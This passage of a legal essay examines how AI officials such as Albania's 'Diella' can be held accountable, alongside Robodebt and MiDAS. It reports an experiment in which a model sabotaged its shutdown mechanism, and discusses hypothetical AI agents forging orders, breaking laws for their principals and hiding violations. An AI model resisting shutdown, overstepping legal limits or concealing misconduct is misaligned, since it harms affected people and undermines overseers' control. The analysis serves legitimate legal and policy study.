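The judges did make some general statements about AI in government, which they noted was a new subject for them. They said that a technological tool such as AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers. They added that the body or official to whom the law gives a power always remains responsible for what happens through the software, and cannot use the technology as an excuse.

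They also listed conditions for using AI in the exercise of public power. There must be a clear and foreseeable legal framework, especially where the results may affect people's rights or duties. Public bodies must provide human oversight, cybersecurity and protection of personal data, and prevent discrimination. They must also be able to suspend the system if somebody might manipulate or compromise the data.

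That last condition is the closest the judgment comes to a procedure for removing an AI official, but as Radio Nacional reports it, it covers only tampering with data. It may not cover a system that breaks the law while running as its designers intended. The press reports mention no order for the government to show that it can suspend Diella, and no deadline for the legal framework. It is also unclear how binding these conditions are, because the court rejected the case without examining its substance, but they would probably carry weight in a later case about a real decision.

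### Is there an enforcement gap?

On one reading, there is nothing for a court to remove, because removal takes away an official's power and the court found that Diella never had any. The decrees name the human who is responsible for Diella, and parliament can remove that person by a vote of no confidence. If a procurement official rejects a bid because of something the software produced, the rejection is the official's decision, and the company can challenge it like any other. If the software issued the rejection alone, the company's case might be even easier, because a tool that cannot hold public powers cannot lawfully exercise them. On this view, the judgment went further than a dismissal, which would have implied that Diella had once been a minister.

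On the other reading, Prime Minister Rama presents Diella, which is software, as a colleague of the ministers, and the government's website lists it among them, but none of the ways of removing a minister works on it. A criminal court can suspend a minister from office, as happened to Balluku, but here there is nobody to suspend. The Constitutional Court can't review the appointment because nobody was appointed. The people who could bring a dispute between state powers are the people who wanted Diella. Rama can retire it whenever he likes, but that is a weak safeguard because he is the person it should restrain.

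The remedy available to the deputies supports the second reading, but it also suggests that they picked an odd target. If the court had struck out the two clauses, the software would still have been running on the same servers. AKSHI could have kept using it on e-Albania, and the judgment would not have stopped it from using the software to process procurement data. The ruling would have removed the only legal text that mentions Diella, which also makes Rama responsible for it. The court's general principle might have filled that gap in responsibility, but a decree that names the prime minister is clearer.

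The first reading is more convincing for Diella as it seems to work today. The gap concerns a title, and a misleading title is a smaller problem than an unlawful decision that nobody can undo. The dissenters have a fair point that the title matters too, because citizens may believe a minister has approved something that no minister has looked at.

However, the first reading depends on humans really making the decisions, and the case did not test this. The majority based its conclusions about Diella's status on the decrees and didn't investigate how procurement officials use the software. If AKSHI built a much stronger system, and officials signed every ranking of bids it produced without reading the bids, no decree would have to change and each award would still carry a human signature. Under the court's reasoning, the system would still be a tool without public power, and 39 deputies who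 tried to have it removed would presumably get the same three answers. A losing company could still challenge its own result, but nobody would have an obvious way to remove the system from the process. Whether the responsible humans would answer for it in practice is a separate question.

### Anila Bisha's lawsuit

Anila Bisha, an actor at Albania's National Theatre who lent Diella her face and voice, did have a direct grievance. She told the television programme *Opinion* that the Ministry of Culture and AKSHI had approached the theatre and asked for her by name. She recorded five hours of text for the assistant and spoke for half an hour without a break so the developers could capture her mouth movements.

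Anila Bisha's contract ran until 31 December 2025 and covered only the assistant on e-Albania, according to NOA's *Aktorja Anila Bisha padit Këshillin e Ministrave dhe AKSHI-n për ‘Diellën’* (2026). At first she took the assistant's promotion to minister in good humour, and on the programme she described her experience with AKSHI as excellent. NOA's *Pas padisë për 'Diellën', reagon për herë të parë aktorja Anila Bisha* (2026) quotes her later telling Deutsche Welle that people who dislike the prime minister might turn their hatred on her, though she had nothing to do with him. Her complaint also described online harassment and unwanted attention in the street.

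Bisha sued the Council of Ministers, AKSHI and a private company called Apel in Tirana's administrative court. NOA's *Kërkoi 1 milion USD nga 'Diella' për përdorim imazhi* (2026) also lists Rama as a defendant. She argued that the government had made a "digital duplicate" of her without her consent and claimed €1 million in damages. She also asked for an interim order that would have stopped the use of her image and personal data until the court decided the case. The government called her claims unfounded.

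On 23 February 2026 Judge Armand Shkurta refused the interim order. NOA reports that he also rejected the damages claim, but Radio Nacional mentions only the interim request, which it says was to suspend Diella until the case was decided. Radio Nacional's version is more plausible, because a judge doesn't normally settle the whole claim when ruling on a temporary measure. Nobody seems to have reported a final judgment since, so the main claim may still be open.

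Bisha's suit avoided the problem that defeated the deputies. She could rely on her contract and the use of her face, without showing that Diella was a minister or that the President had overstepped his powers. But the suit could only have affected Diella's face and voice. If she had won, AKSHI could have given the same software a new avatar the next day, perhaps a drawn one not based on a real person, and the system would have continued whatever it does with procurement data. A ruling in her favour would have compensated her and embarrassed the government, which are good reasons to sue, but it would not have been a way to control an AI official.

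### The investigation of AKSHI's managers

Criminal law does apply to the people who run AKSHI, the agency that built Diella. In December 2025 its director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, were placed under house arrest while SPAK investigated them on suspicion of rigging tenders. House arrest during an investigation is a precaution and does not establish guilt.

The case concerns human managers who were suspected of manipulating contracts, and the suspicion did not involve any act of the software. The case is connected to the AI minister, Diella, because the suspects ran the agency responsible for the software and Rama had promised that Diella would end corruption in tenders.

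The investigation is still relevant to how far anyone can trust Diella. The managers of an agency like AKSHI can influence what data a procurement system receives, which bids it flags and who sees the results. If they are corrupt, they could make the system favour a company while its rankings still look neutral. Prosecutors can use their usual powers against such managers, and did so here within three months of Diella's promotion. But those powers apply only to the managers; the house arrests did not suspend the software, and Diella was still making public appearances with Rama the following August.

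## Can an AI official be sued, prosecuted or punished?

Albanian prosecutors could put AKSHI's managers under house arrest, but they could not charge Diella. Courts elsewhere are in much the same position. Nobody can successfully sue, prosecute or jail software, and the reasons differ slightly for each.

### What the law requires of a defendant

Section 1983, the US statute that lets people sue state and local officials, applies only to a "person". Since 1978 the Supreme Court has read that word to include cities and counties, though not states. It doesn't include software. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues go further in *Law-Following AI* (2025), writing that an AI agent is not a person under any law. A program would also have no assets to pay someone who won a case against it.

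Most serious crimes also require a mental state. Krook (2026) writes in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that under current criminal law an AI agent lacks personhood, the capacity to act and a guilty mind. He discusses an English case in which Jaswant Singh Chail entered royal grounds with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill the Queen. Chail had told a chatbot companion that he was an assassin, and the chatbot replied that it was impressed. The judge found that its encouragement was part of the reason for the crime. A human friend who sent the same messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory, because in English law a few approving words can be enough. The court did not decide whether the chatbot was culpable.

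Courts can convict companies, even though companies don't have minds either. Under US federal law, a company can be guilty of what its employees do on its behalf, because courts treat the employees' guilty state of mind as the company's. This rule doesn't help much if an AI official does something that no human intended.

A court can punish contempt only if there is somebody to fine or jail. Jailing Kim Davis, a county clerk, got marriage licences issued again in her county, but a judge cannot jail a licensing program, and a fine would fall on its owner. The judge can instead order the humans in charge to stop the program from taking a particular action, and punish them if they disobey. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that an AI agent built only to be loyal to its principal would then look for ways to help that principal that carry no risk of contempt.

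### The AI warden

O'Keefe and colleagues use a hypothetical prison to show what can happen when software replaces an official. In the first version, the warden is human. A state prisoner needs a daily dose of medicine for a month to avoid permanent damage to their eyesight. After the prisoner says something disrespectful to a guard, the warden decides to make an example of them and forges a note from the prison doctor telling the pharmacist to stop the medicine. The prisoner tries to reach a lawyer, who could ask a judge for an emergency order, but the lawyer can't return the call until the next day, and by then the damage is permanent.

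This prisoner can sue the warden under section 1983. Deliberately interfering with prescribed treatment violates the Eighth Amendment, which bans cruel and unusual punishment. The Supreme Court established this in 1976, so qualified immunity would probably not protect the warden. The prisoner can't sue the state for damages, but the state will probably indemnify the warden, so the prisoner is likely to get the money anyway.

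In the second version an AI agent runs the prison and sends orders to the staff through a digital interface. It forges the same note, with the same result. The prisoner now has three possible claims, and all of them fail:

1. **Against the warden.** The AI warden is not a "person", so section 1983 does not apply to it.
2. **Against the state.** The state is immune, as before. It also has no damages to cover on the warden's behalf, because no court can award any against the AI warden.
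3. **Against the medical staff.** The staff believed a forged note. An accidental failure to provide treatment does not normally violate the Eighth Amendment.

The prisoner has lost their sight and will receive nothing. The state would have paid for the injury if the warden had been human, so replacing the warden with software saves it money whenever something like this happens.

### What the example assumes

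The example depends on the state having almost total immunity. O'Keefe and colleagues had Alabama in mind, where a court has called the state's immunity "almost invincible". Many other states allow lawsuits over at least some injuries that public employees cause. The prisoner might recover something there, though these laws often cap damages or exclude certain claims. But if a law covers only what employees do, the prisoner could again be left without a claim, because the AI may not count as an employee. The federal government, for example, accepts liability for wrongful acts by an "employee of the Government", so a federal prisoner would probably have to show that a human employee was careless in installing or supervising the software.

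The example also depends on the prison being run by a state. A county that runs a jail can be sued under section 1983, because it counts as a "person" under that law and does not share the state's immunity. The prisoner would have to show that a county policy caused the violation. A decision to let software run the jail unsupervised looks like a policy, but a court might still want evidence that the county knew the danger.

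There may be no human at fault either. But if an official knew that the AI warden had forged notes before and left it running, the prisoner could try to sue that official. The prisoner could also try to sue a pharmacist who saw that the note was suspicious and ignored this.

Finally, the example concerns damages. If the lawyer had answered the phone, a judge could have ordered the human officials responsible for the prison to provide the medicine, and the state's immunity would generally not have blocked the order.

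The argument works only under fairly narrow conditions. It is strongest where a state is hard to sue, the injury happens quickly and no particular human did anything wrong. The last condition would become more common if governments gave AI agents more freedom.

### Why threats work badly on an AI henchman

Fear of punishment can also prevent violations. O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchman" for an AI agent that is loyal to its principal and breaks the law when that serves the principal. They compare it to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's 1897 "bad man", who cares about the law only because of what might happen to him if he breaks it. An AI henchman has nothing of its own to lose, so the consequences that matter are those for its principal.

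Suppose, using invented numbers, that an unlawful act would gain the principal 100 and has a 10% chance of being detected. The henchman obeys the law only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection is more than 100, so the penalty must be more than 1,000.

| Penalty for the principal | Chance of detection | Expected cost | What the henchman does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | 50 | Breaks the law |
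| 1,500 | 10% | 150 | Obeys |
| 1,500 | 5% | 75 | Breaks the law |
| None, because the principal is immune | 10% | 0 | Breaks the law |

With a 10% chance of detection, the penalty has to be more than 1,000. If the principal is immune, no penalty, however large, makes any difference.

Suppose a human subordinate would gain 5 from pleasing her boss and lose 300 if she went to prison. If the chance of prison is 10%, her expected loss is 30, so she refuses to break the law, even if her boss is immune and would gain 100. Prosecutors can therefore restrain a powerful person by threatening the people who carry out the orders, but they can't do this if the subordinate is an AI henchman.

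The third row of the table may be the most worrying, because a capable agent can reduce the chance of detection. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) imagine agents at the US tax authority that select political opponents for audits without leaving any record of a decision to do so. A henchman might also hide a violation from its principal, who could then honestly deny knowing about it. This would reduce both the chance of detection and the penalty the principal could expect.

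Real AI agents may not make such a calculation. An agent might break a law it misunderstood, and a higher penalty for its principal would not correct the misunderstanding. Developers can also train agents to refuse unlawful requests instead of relying on punishment. Humans don't always calculate either, and many obey the law because they accept it. The calculation shows what happens if a government relies on threats alone.

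### Sanctions on the software itself

Some scholars want the law to act on the AI agent directly. Kolt lists possible sanctions, including disabling or deregistering an agent, banning it from certain activities, confiscating its assets, and modifying or destroying it. He warns that such sanctions would be very difficult to design.

Disabling an agent stops it from issuing unlawful orders even if it has no interest in its own future. Deterrence works only if the agent changes its behaviour beforehand to avoid the sanction. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, think this is realistic. They argue that an AI agent is useful because it pursues goals and adapts to obstacles, and that a legal sanction is another obstacle. In their view, the agent doesn't need to feel fear or be conscious, since even *E. coli* swim towards nutrients and away from toxins.

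In an online simulation, language models responded to changing legal incentives. Doing so at work in a ministry would be harder, because an agent would have to know about the sanction, expect a court to impose it and recognise that its planned action was illegal.

The law would have to change before a court could impose such sanctions. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan propose the modest change of making AI agents "legal actors" that have duties but not necessarily rights. A court could then find that the AI warden itself broke the law. The court would still have to decide what the software knew, because a prisoner who sues over medical neglect must show that the official knew of a serious risk and disregarded it. Records of the software's inputs and reasoning might be better evidence than a human's memory. But it isn't obvious that software "knows" something just because it opened a file containing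 that information.

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) see personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can assign separately. A court could then sanction an AI agent that has no right to vote, for example, without first having to settle whether it is conscious. The agent would need to be "addressable", meaning it has a stable name or registration through which others can find it and hold it responsible.

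Legislators have shown little enthusiasm for AI personhood. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would be responsible for the damage they cause. By 2020 the Parliament's proposals for liability rules instead stated that AI systems have no legal personality. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against granting AI legal personhood.

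### A fund for damages, or less computing power

If an AI official could own property, it could have a fund for paying damages. Roman law had a similar arrangement for slaves, who could not own property but could manage a fund called a *peculium*. People who dealt with a slave could generally claim from the master up to the value of the fund. Some writers on robots have proposed a "digital peculium" on this model.

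Suppose the AI warden's fund contains $200,000 and a court values the prisoner's eyesight at $2 million. The prisoner would get a tenth of that. The money in the fund would presumably come from the state. If the state is willing to pay, it could instead accept liability for what its software does, and the prisoner could then claim the full amount without the law having to create a new kind of legal person.

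A fund would only deter an AI official that has some use for the money, and such an official would also have a reason to hide its mistakes. However, *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) argues that AI systems have more reason to work within a legal system that takes their wants and needs into account. That may be a good argument for independent AI agents in the economy, but it is less attractive for officials, who should not have a personal interest in the cases they decide.

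Taking away computing power doesn't require a fund. Arbel and colleagues point out that an AI agent can't run without computing power, and that with more of it an agent can run more copies and reason for longer. A court could therefore make an agent's goals harder to achieve, whatever they are, by cutting its computing power. But if the agent is an official that pays benefits, the people waiting for their money would suffer most.

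Restricting an AI official's network access could be more precise than shutting it down. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that when an AI agent commits a breach, the other agents that deal with it restrict what it may do in proportion to the breach, and restore its standing once it has made amends. The proposal is modelled on a hunting band that shunned one of its members, Cephu, until he rejoined the group. In government, the tax authority's systems could stop sharing data with a benefits system until the benefits agency had repaid the people it wronged. The paper concedes that nobody knows whether disapproval from other agents would change an agent's later behaviour. But cutting off the data would limit the damage either way and put pressure on the benefits agency's staff.

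### Which copy is the offender?

To punish an AI agent, a court first has to identify it. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with a story set in 2030, in which a man lets an AI assistant improve his slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult another company's model and a group of small, cheap agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because his home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The small agents no longer exist. The log shows which copy of the assistant approved the connection, but nobody admits to running it.

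Arbel and colleagues distinguish two problems in identifying who is responsible when an AI official breaks the law. "Thin" identification means connecting an act to a responsible human. "Thick" identification means working out which AI systems form a single agent with its own goals. Thick identification matters because a sanction deters only if it affects the agent that broke the law, or something that agent's goals depend on.

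The paper explains thick identification with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If instead both twins are happy as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will gladly confess to whatever Betty did, and a court has to punish both to deter either.

It is hard to tell which of these situations a group of AI agents is in. Agents can work in swarms, and models from different companies can cooperate. An agent can change gradually through updates until little of the original remains, or exist for only a few seconds. Copies can inherit different parts of the original's memory and instructions. Researchers also can't reliably read a model's goals from its weights, so they have to infer them from its behaviour.

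Whether a model resists being shut down may depend on how the instruction is worded. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when the instruction was to allow "the machine", rather than "yourself", to be shut down. Several models resisted more when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy. This suggests that for some models, deleting one copy matters less if others remain.

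Suppose the AI warden runs as forty instances, one for each cell block, and one of them forged the note. Punishing all forty would be unfair if they were human wardens. But the instances run on the same weights, so a court that wants to prevent another forgery should probably stop all of them. If the court instead wants to give the offender what it deserves, it has to find the one instance that forged the note, which may have shut down minutes later.

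People who only want an unlawful decision reversed often don't have to identify which copy of the AI was involved, because they can challenge the agency that made the decision. Identifying the copy matters more for punishing it or banning its future use.

### Companies run by AI

*How to Count AIs* proposes the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI agents run. It can own property, make contracts and be sued, and its owners' names are on record.

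An A-corp acts through a secret digital key held by an AI manager. The manager can issue limited permissions to other agents, such as permission to spend up to $100. The A-corp's bank and business partners check each permission against a public register before they accept a transaction. If an agent uses a valid permission, the law treats its actions as the A-corp's, and the A-corp can't escape liability by blaming a rogue copy. Investigators can trace the permission back to the A-corp and its human owners, which achieves thin identification.

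Thick identification is supposed to follow from the A-corp's control of money and computing power. Its AI managers need both to pursue their goals, so they have a reason to give broad permissions only to agents that share those goals. If they choose badly, the A-corp wastes its money, pays damages and eventually fails. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents that respond to legal penalties. A court would then not need to know how many AI systems an A-corp contains.

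Registration of this kind could help a government carry out thin identification. If every order from the AI warden carried a digital signature, investigators could trace it to the system that issued it and the human who authorised that system. A public body could introduce this scheme without making the software a legal person.

The rest of the scheme suits government less well. An A-corp that keeps breaking the law can run out of money, but a ministry gets a new budget every year. A state that owned an A-corp would also have to give up its immunity before anyone could collect damages from it. Competition can't remove a badly run AI warden, because prisoners can't choose another prison.

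### Forfeited objects and arrested ships

Courts have acted against objects before. Under the old English law of deodand, an object that caused a person's death was forfeit to the Crown. A coroner's jury valued the object, and the owner usually paid that amount. In 1841 a train ran into a landslip at Sonning, near Reading, and several passengers died. The jury set a deodand of £1,000 on the engine and wagons. Parliament abolished deodands in 1846, and in the same year gave the families of people killed by wrongful acts a right to compensation.

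Deodand would be a poor model for AI officials, even though it applied whether or not the object had a mind or the owner had done wrong. The payment depended on the value of the object rather than the loss to the family, and one copy of a program is worth almost nothing. Also, if the state's own software killed somebody, the state would forfeit it to itself.

Lawsuits against ships are a more useful precedent. Leibo and colleagues explain that a shipowner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so maritime law lets a court arrest the ship itself. If the owner doesn't pay, the court can sell the ship to satisfy the claim. They suggest that a court could similarly seize an AI agent's money or "arrest" its core software, particularly if the agent has outlived its owner or nobody can identify its owner.

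Seizing a ship puts pressure on its owner because the ship is valuable and there is usually only one of it. Software is easy to copy, so seizing one copy puts little pressure on anybody. O'Keefe and colleagues note that proceedings against a thing are really about the rights of the humans connected with it.

The comparison is weaker still for government property. Since 1920, US law has protected the federal government's own ships from arrest and let people with claims sue the government, as their owner, instead. Making the owner liable in the same way would have helped the prisoner in the AI warden example.

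### Would personhood protect the humans?

An AI official that can be held liable would be a convenient scapegoat. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* asks how manufacturers might use the existence of AI persons to shield themselves from liability. A minister could similarly blame the AI official, pay a small sum from the official's fund and keep the policy that caused the problem.

Arbel and colleagues reply that the law can hold both an agent and its principal responsible. If a Walmart employee murders people, the employee is liable, and so is Walmart if it ordered the attack or could easily have prevented it. The owners of an A-corp would normally risk only what they had invested in it. But courts could make them pay more if they had underfunded it or used it for fraud, and owners who ordered something illegal would be liable themselves.

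This is a reasonable answer for private companies. But ministers don't own a share of the AI systems they use, so they lose nothing when a system pays damages, and many of them have some immunity. A law that made AI officials liable would at least have to specify that this liability is in addition to any human's. Krook finds criminal responsibility for AI agents unsatisfying on practical grounds and would rather extend the liability of users and developers.

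### The same software under a new name

A sanctioned agent could also return under a new identity. Arbel and colleagues' proposal would make this unattractive, because a new A-corp would start without money or a reputation, and companies that sell computing power would prefer registered customers. They accept that registration would eventually have to be compulsory, since some agents will lie about their identity and some of their business partners would prefer not to know it.

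The agency that appoints an AI official supplies its data, budget and legal authority. The official doesn't have to build up a reputation or buy its own computing power, so a successor can start with full powers on its first day. But this makes a ban easier to enforce, because it only has to bind the agencies.

It is difficult to decide what the ban should cover. If it covers only one set of weights, the vendor can change a few numbers and sell the system again. If it covers every later version, it also excludes one in which the vendor has fixed the fault. Somebody would have to test a new version, because the version number doesn't show whether the vendor has repaired the system or just renamed it.

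### The retribution gap

Even a sanction that prevents further violations may leave victims dissatisfied. The legal philosopher John Danaher described this problem in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016). When somebody suffers serious harm, people look for a culprit who deserves to be punished. A robot does not deserve punishment, because it isn't morally to blame. Its makers and users may not deserve it either, if they neither intended nor could have foreseen the harm. People then want retribution but have no suitable target. Danaher warned that they might punish a scapegoat or lose confidence in the law.

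*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), by Gabriel Lima and colleagues, reports two studies with 3,559 participants. Participants wanted to punish automated agents even though they did not think the agents had mental states. They also did not believe that the punishment would achieve deterrence or retribution, and they were unwilling to let the agents own assets.

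One could reply that the law should not try to satisfy a wish for retribution. Danaher saw the gap as an opportunity for people who want a less retributive justice system. This may be little comfort to a prisoner who has lost their sight. But victims often also want an explanation, an apology and some assurance that the same thing won't happen to anyone else. A public inquiry and compensation could provide these without anyone pretending that the software had suffered.

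There is no retribution gap if a human ordered the violation, because that person is a suitable target for punishment. The danger is that the government makes a show of deleting the software and the public is satisfied before anyone asks who gave the order.

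## Do the people behind the system answer for it?

It is easy to accept that humans are responsible for what an AI official does, but this principle doesn't show that they ever face consequences. Many people would say that it hardly matters whether a court can punish software, because a human is always responsible for it. Albania's Constitutional Court took this view when it said that officials cannot use the technology as an excuse.

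Two automated systems, Robodebt in Australia and MiDAS in the US state of Michigan, have been through enough inquiries and lawsuits to test the claim. Both applied fixed rules that people had written, with no language model or other component that learns, so tracing responsibility should have been fairly easy.

### How Robodebt produced debts

Centrelink, the Australian welfare agency, based each fortnight's benefit on what the person had earned in that fortnight. Robodebt divided the tax office's yearly income figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

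Suppose a waiter earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year and then loses his job. He claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports that he has no income. To keep the sums simple, assume the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above A$100.

| | Real income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each benefit fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
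| Benefit due each fortnight | A$600 | A$150 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$7,800 | A$1,950 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

The waiter has done nothing wrong but gets a bill for A$5,850. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) points out that averaging gives the right answer only for people with a steady income. People who move in and out of work usually don't have one.

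Recipients could correct the figure, but they had to find the evidence themselves, whereas Centrelink had previously used its legal powers to get payslips and bank statements. Recipients had to reconstruct pay periods that were sometimes years old, and if they failed, the system applied the average automatically.

The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019, when the government conceded in a test case that an average alone could not prove a debt. By then it had unlawfully raised A$1.73 billion in debts against 433,000 people, according to Jones's *Fearful and forceless*, which is highly critical of the ministers involved. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that some victims went without food and some killed themselves. In *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026), Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, told Michael West Media that Centrelink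 took A$11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017.

### What happened to the Robodebt officials

A new government set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, in August 2022. A sealed chapter of its July 2023 report recommended that the police, the anti-corruption commission, a legal professional body and the public service investigate particular people. All of these investigations have since finished, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026).

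The Public Service Commission examined 16 current and former officials and found that 12 had broken the code of conduct, 97 times in all. Most of the breaches were failures to take care or to uphold the service's values, but seven involved giving false or misleading information. Independent advisers recommended demoting two people, cutting the pay of one, fining three and reprimanding five. Some people faced more than one of these penalties. One person retired before the penalty could take effect, so only four people were penalised.

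The others had already left the public service, and the law allows no penalty for someone who has left. They only have to disclose the finding if asked when applying for government work in the next five years. The two most senior were Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, former heads of the department that ran Robodebt, who together committed 25 of the breaches, according to the welfare organisation ACOSS. Parliament had to amend the law in August 2024 to make clear that the commission could examine former department heads. The commission noted that the recommended penalty for some of those who had left might well have been dismissal.

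The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the six people referred to it. IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals* reports that the commission argued it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and could not impose a penalty anyway. It reversed its decision after an independent inquiry into it, and began investigating in April 2025.

In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials of another department who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015. Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during a 2017 investigation of the scheme, according to the commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026). The commission cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison,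 who had initiated the scheme as social services minister and later became prime minister. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the commission blamed the departments for his failure to realise that their advice was misleading.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission didn't refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, because a court could not use key admissions that witnesses made during the investigation. The commission can force people to answer its questions, but in return the law keeps most of their answers out of a criminal trial, so the power that helped it find out what had happened also made it harder to punish anyone.

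The government paid far more than any official did. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a first settlement of A$112 million, which mainly covered interest on money the government had wrongly taken, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The victims' lawyers appealed against the settlement in 2024, after the Royal Commission revealed more about what officials knew. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs.

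The court approved the new deal in June 2026. About 125,000 people registered, which works out to an average of A$3,800 each. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the fixed payments should go out by March 2027, but people who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

### MiDAS and the automatic fraud findings

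Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. Private contractors helped design and build it, and the agency wanted it to decide as much of each claim as possible without staff.

MiDAS compared claimants' reports with records from employers and other agencies. According to the summary of *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a ruling by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, MiDAS found fraud if a claimant had reported no income for a week in a quarter in which they earned something. Robodebt made much the same mistake, using a year instead of a quarter. MiDAS then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire. Some answers led to a finding of fraud, as did failing to reply.

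Grant Bauserman had received unemployment benefits for about six months. In December 2014, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency told him that he had misled it and owed $19,910, including penalties and interest. He protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund anyway in June 2015. Three months later, it accepted that he had been entitled to the benefits and had concealed nothing, and it returned the money (*Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, Michigan Supreme Court, 2022).

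The agency switched off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Its first review, of 22,427 findings, found that about 93% were wrong. A later and larger review found that 85% of about 40,000 findings made by the software alone were wrong. The agency also checked about 22,600 findings in which staff had played some part, and 44% of those were wrong. Human involvement seems to have helped a lot, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and a 44% error rate is still indefensible for fraud accusations.

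### The lawsuits against officials and contractors

In 2017 a group of claimants sued nineteen members of the agency's staff and three contractors in *Cahoo v. SAS*. The surviving claim was that the defendants had taken the claimants' property without due process, meaning fair notice and a chance to be heard. By 2021 five officials and two companies remained as defendants. The Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* describes what each had done.

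| Defendant | Part in MiDAS | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sharon Moffett-Massey, agency director from April 2014 | Had the final say over forms and changes to the system | Qualified immunity, 2023 |
| Stephen Geskey, head of policy | Approved some of the forms, but says he advised against the rules for finding fraud | Qualified immunity, 2023 |
| Shemin Blundell, head of collections | Worked on the design with the vendor, then on recovering money | Claim dismissed, 2021 |
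| Doris Mitchell, bankruptcy unit | Sent files to the state's lawyers and did not know about the automatic findings | Claim dismissed, 2021 |
| Debra Singleton, collections | Phoned claimants about payments and had no power to stop collection | Claim dismissed, 2021 |
| CSG, consultancy | Helped to specify the system and manage the project | Settled, 2024 |
| FAST, vendor | Built and configured the system | Settled, 2024 |

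The appeals court had said in 2019 that any reasonable official would know it was unconstitutional to take people's property in the way the claimants alleged. But the trial judge later refused to let the case proceed as a class action, which left four people with separate claims. The agency had in fact sent each of them notices with a right of appeal, and had taken their money only months or years later. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), two of the three judges on the Sixth Circuit panel held that no earlier case had clearly established that such forms and procedures were inadequate. Moffett-Massey and Geskey therefore had qualified immunity, although the judges agreed that MiDAS was "difficult to defend as a matter of policy".

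Judge Alice Batchelder dissented. She thought that the agency injured people when it declared them guilty, whether or not it had collected the money, and that thousands of them had learned of the accusation only afterwards. The two officials seemed to her to be offering their own incompetence as an excuse, and she thought a jury should have heard the case.

The claimants worried that the ruling would let officials escape liability by handing unconstitutional conduct to a computer. The majority answered that they would have decided the same way if staff had run the whole process. That is probably right, and it means that software did not create this immunity. But a clerk who had to accuse honest people one at a time might have noticed that something was wrong, and would have taken a very long time to accuse 40,000 of them.

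### The lawsuit against the state

Bauserman and others sued the agency instead of its staff, relying on Michigan's constitution. In 2022 the state's Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people can claim damages from the state when it violates their constitutional rights, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another adequate remedy exists. Two dissenters thought only the legislature should create a right to damages. The third would have kept an older test, and thought these claimants could not get damages under it.

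The state settled for $20 million within three months, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. A lawyer for the claimants said everyone in the class would get back more than they had lost, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*. But the class included only about 3,200 people. The agency had wrongly accused roughly 40,000, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). The settlement covered only people who had lost money without a hearing, and the state's deadline for such claims, six months from the loss, excluded others. Karl Williams, one of the three original claimants, had missed it.

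MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that the settlement money came from funds the legislature had set aside. Michigan's taxpayers, presumably including some of the victims, therefore paid for the agency's mistake.

### The Dutch fines

In the Netherlands, an independent regulator fined the tax administration, a penalty missing from both of these cases. The administration, which also pays childcare benefits, had over several years wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded large sums back. In December 2021 the data protection authority fined it €2.75 million for unlawfully keeping and using data on applicants' nationality, partly in software that selected applications for closer checks. In April 2022 the authority fined it another €3.7 million over a blacklist of about 270,000 people suspected of fraud, some of them wrongly.

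The authority formally fined the minister of finance, who was legally responsible for the data. Fines of this kind go to the treasury, which the same minister runs, so the state as a whole lost nothing. The parents received none of the money. Together, the two fines would have paid the standard €30,000 compensation to 215 parents.

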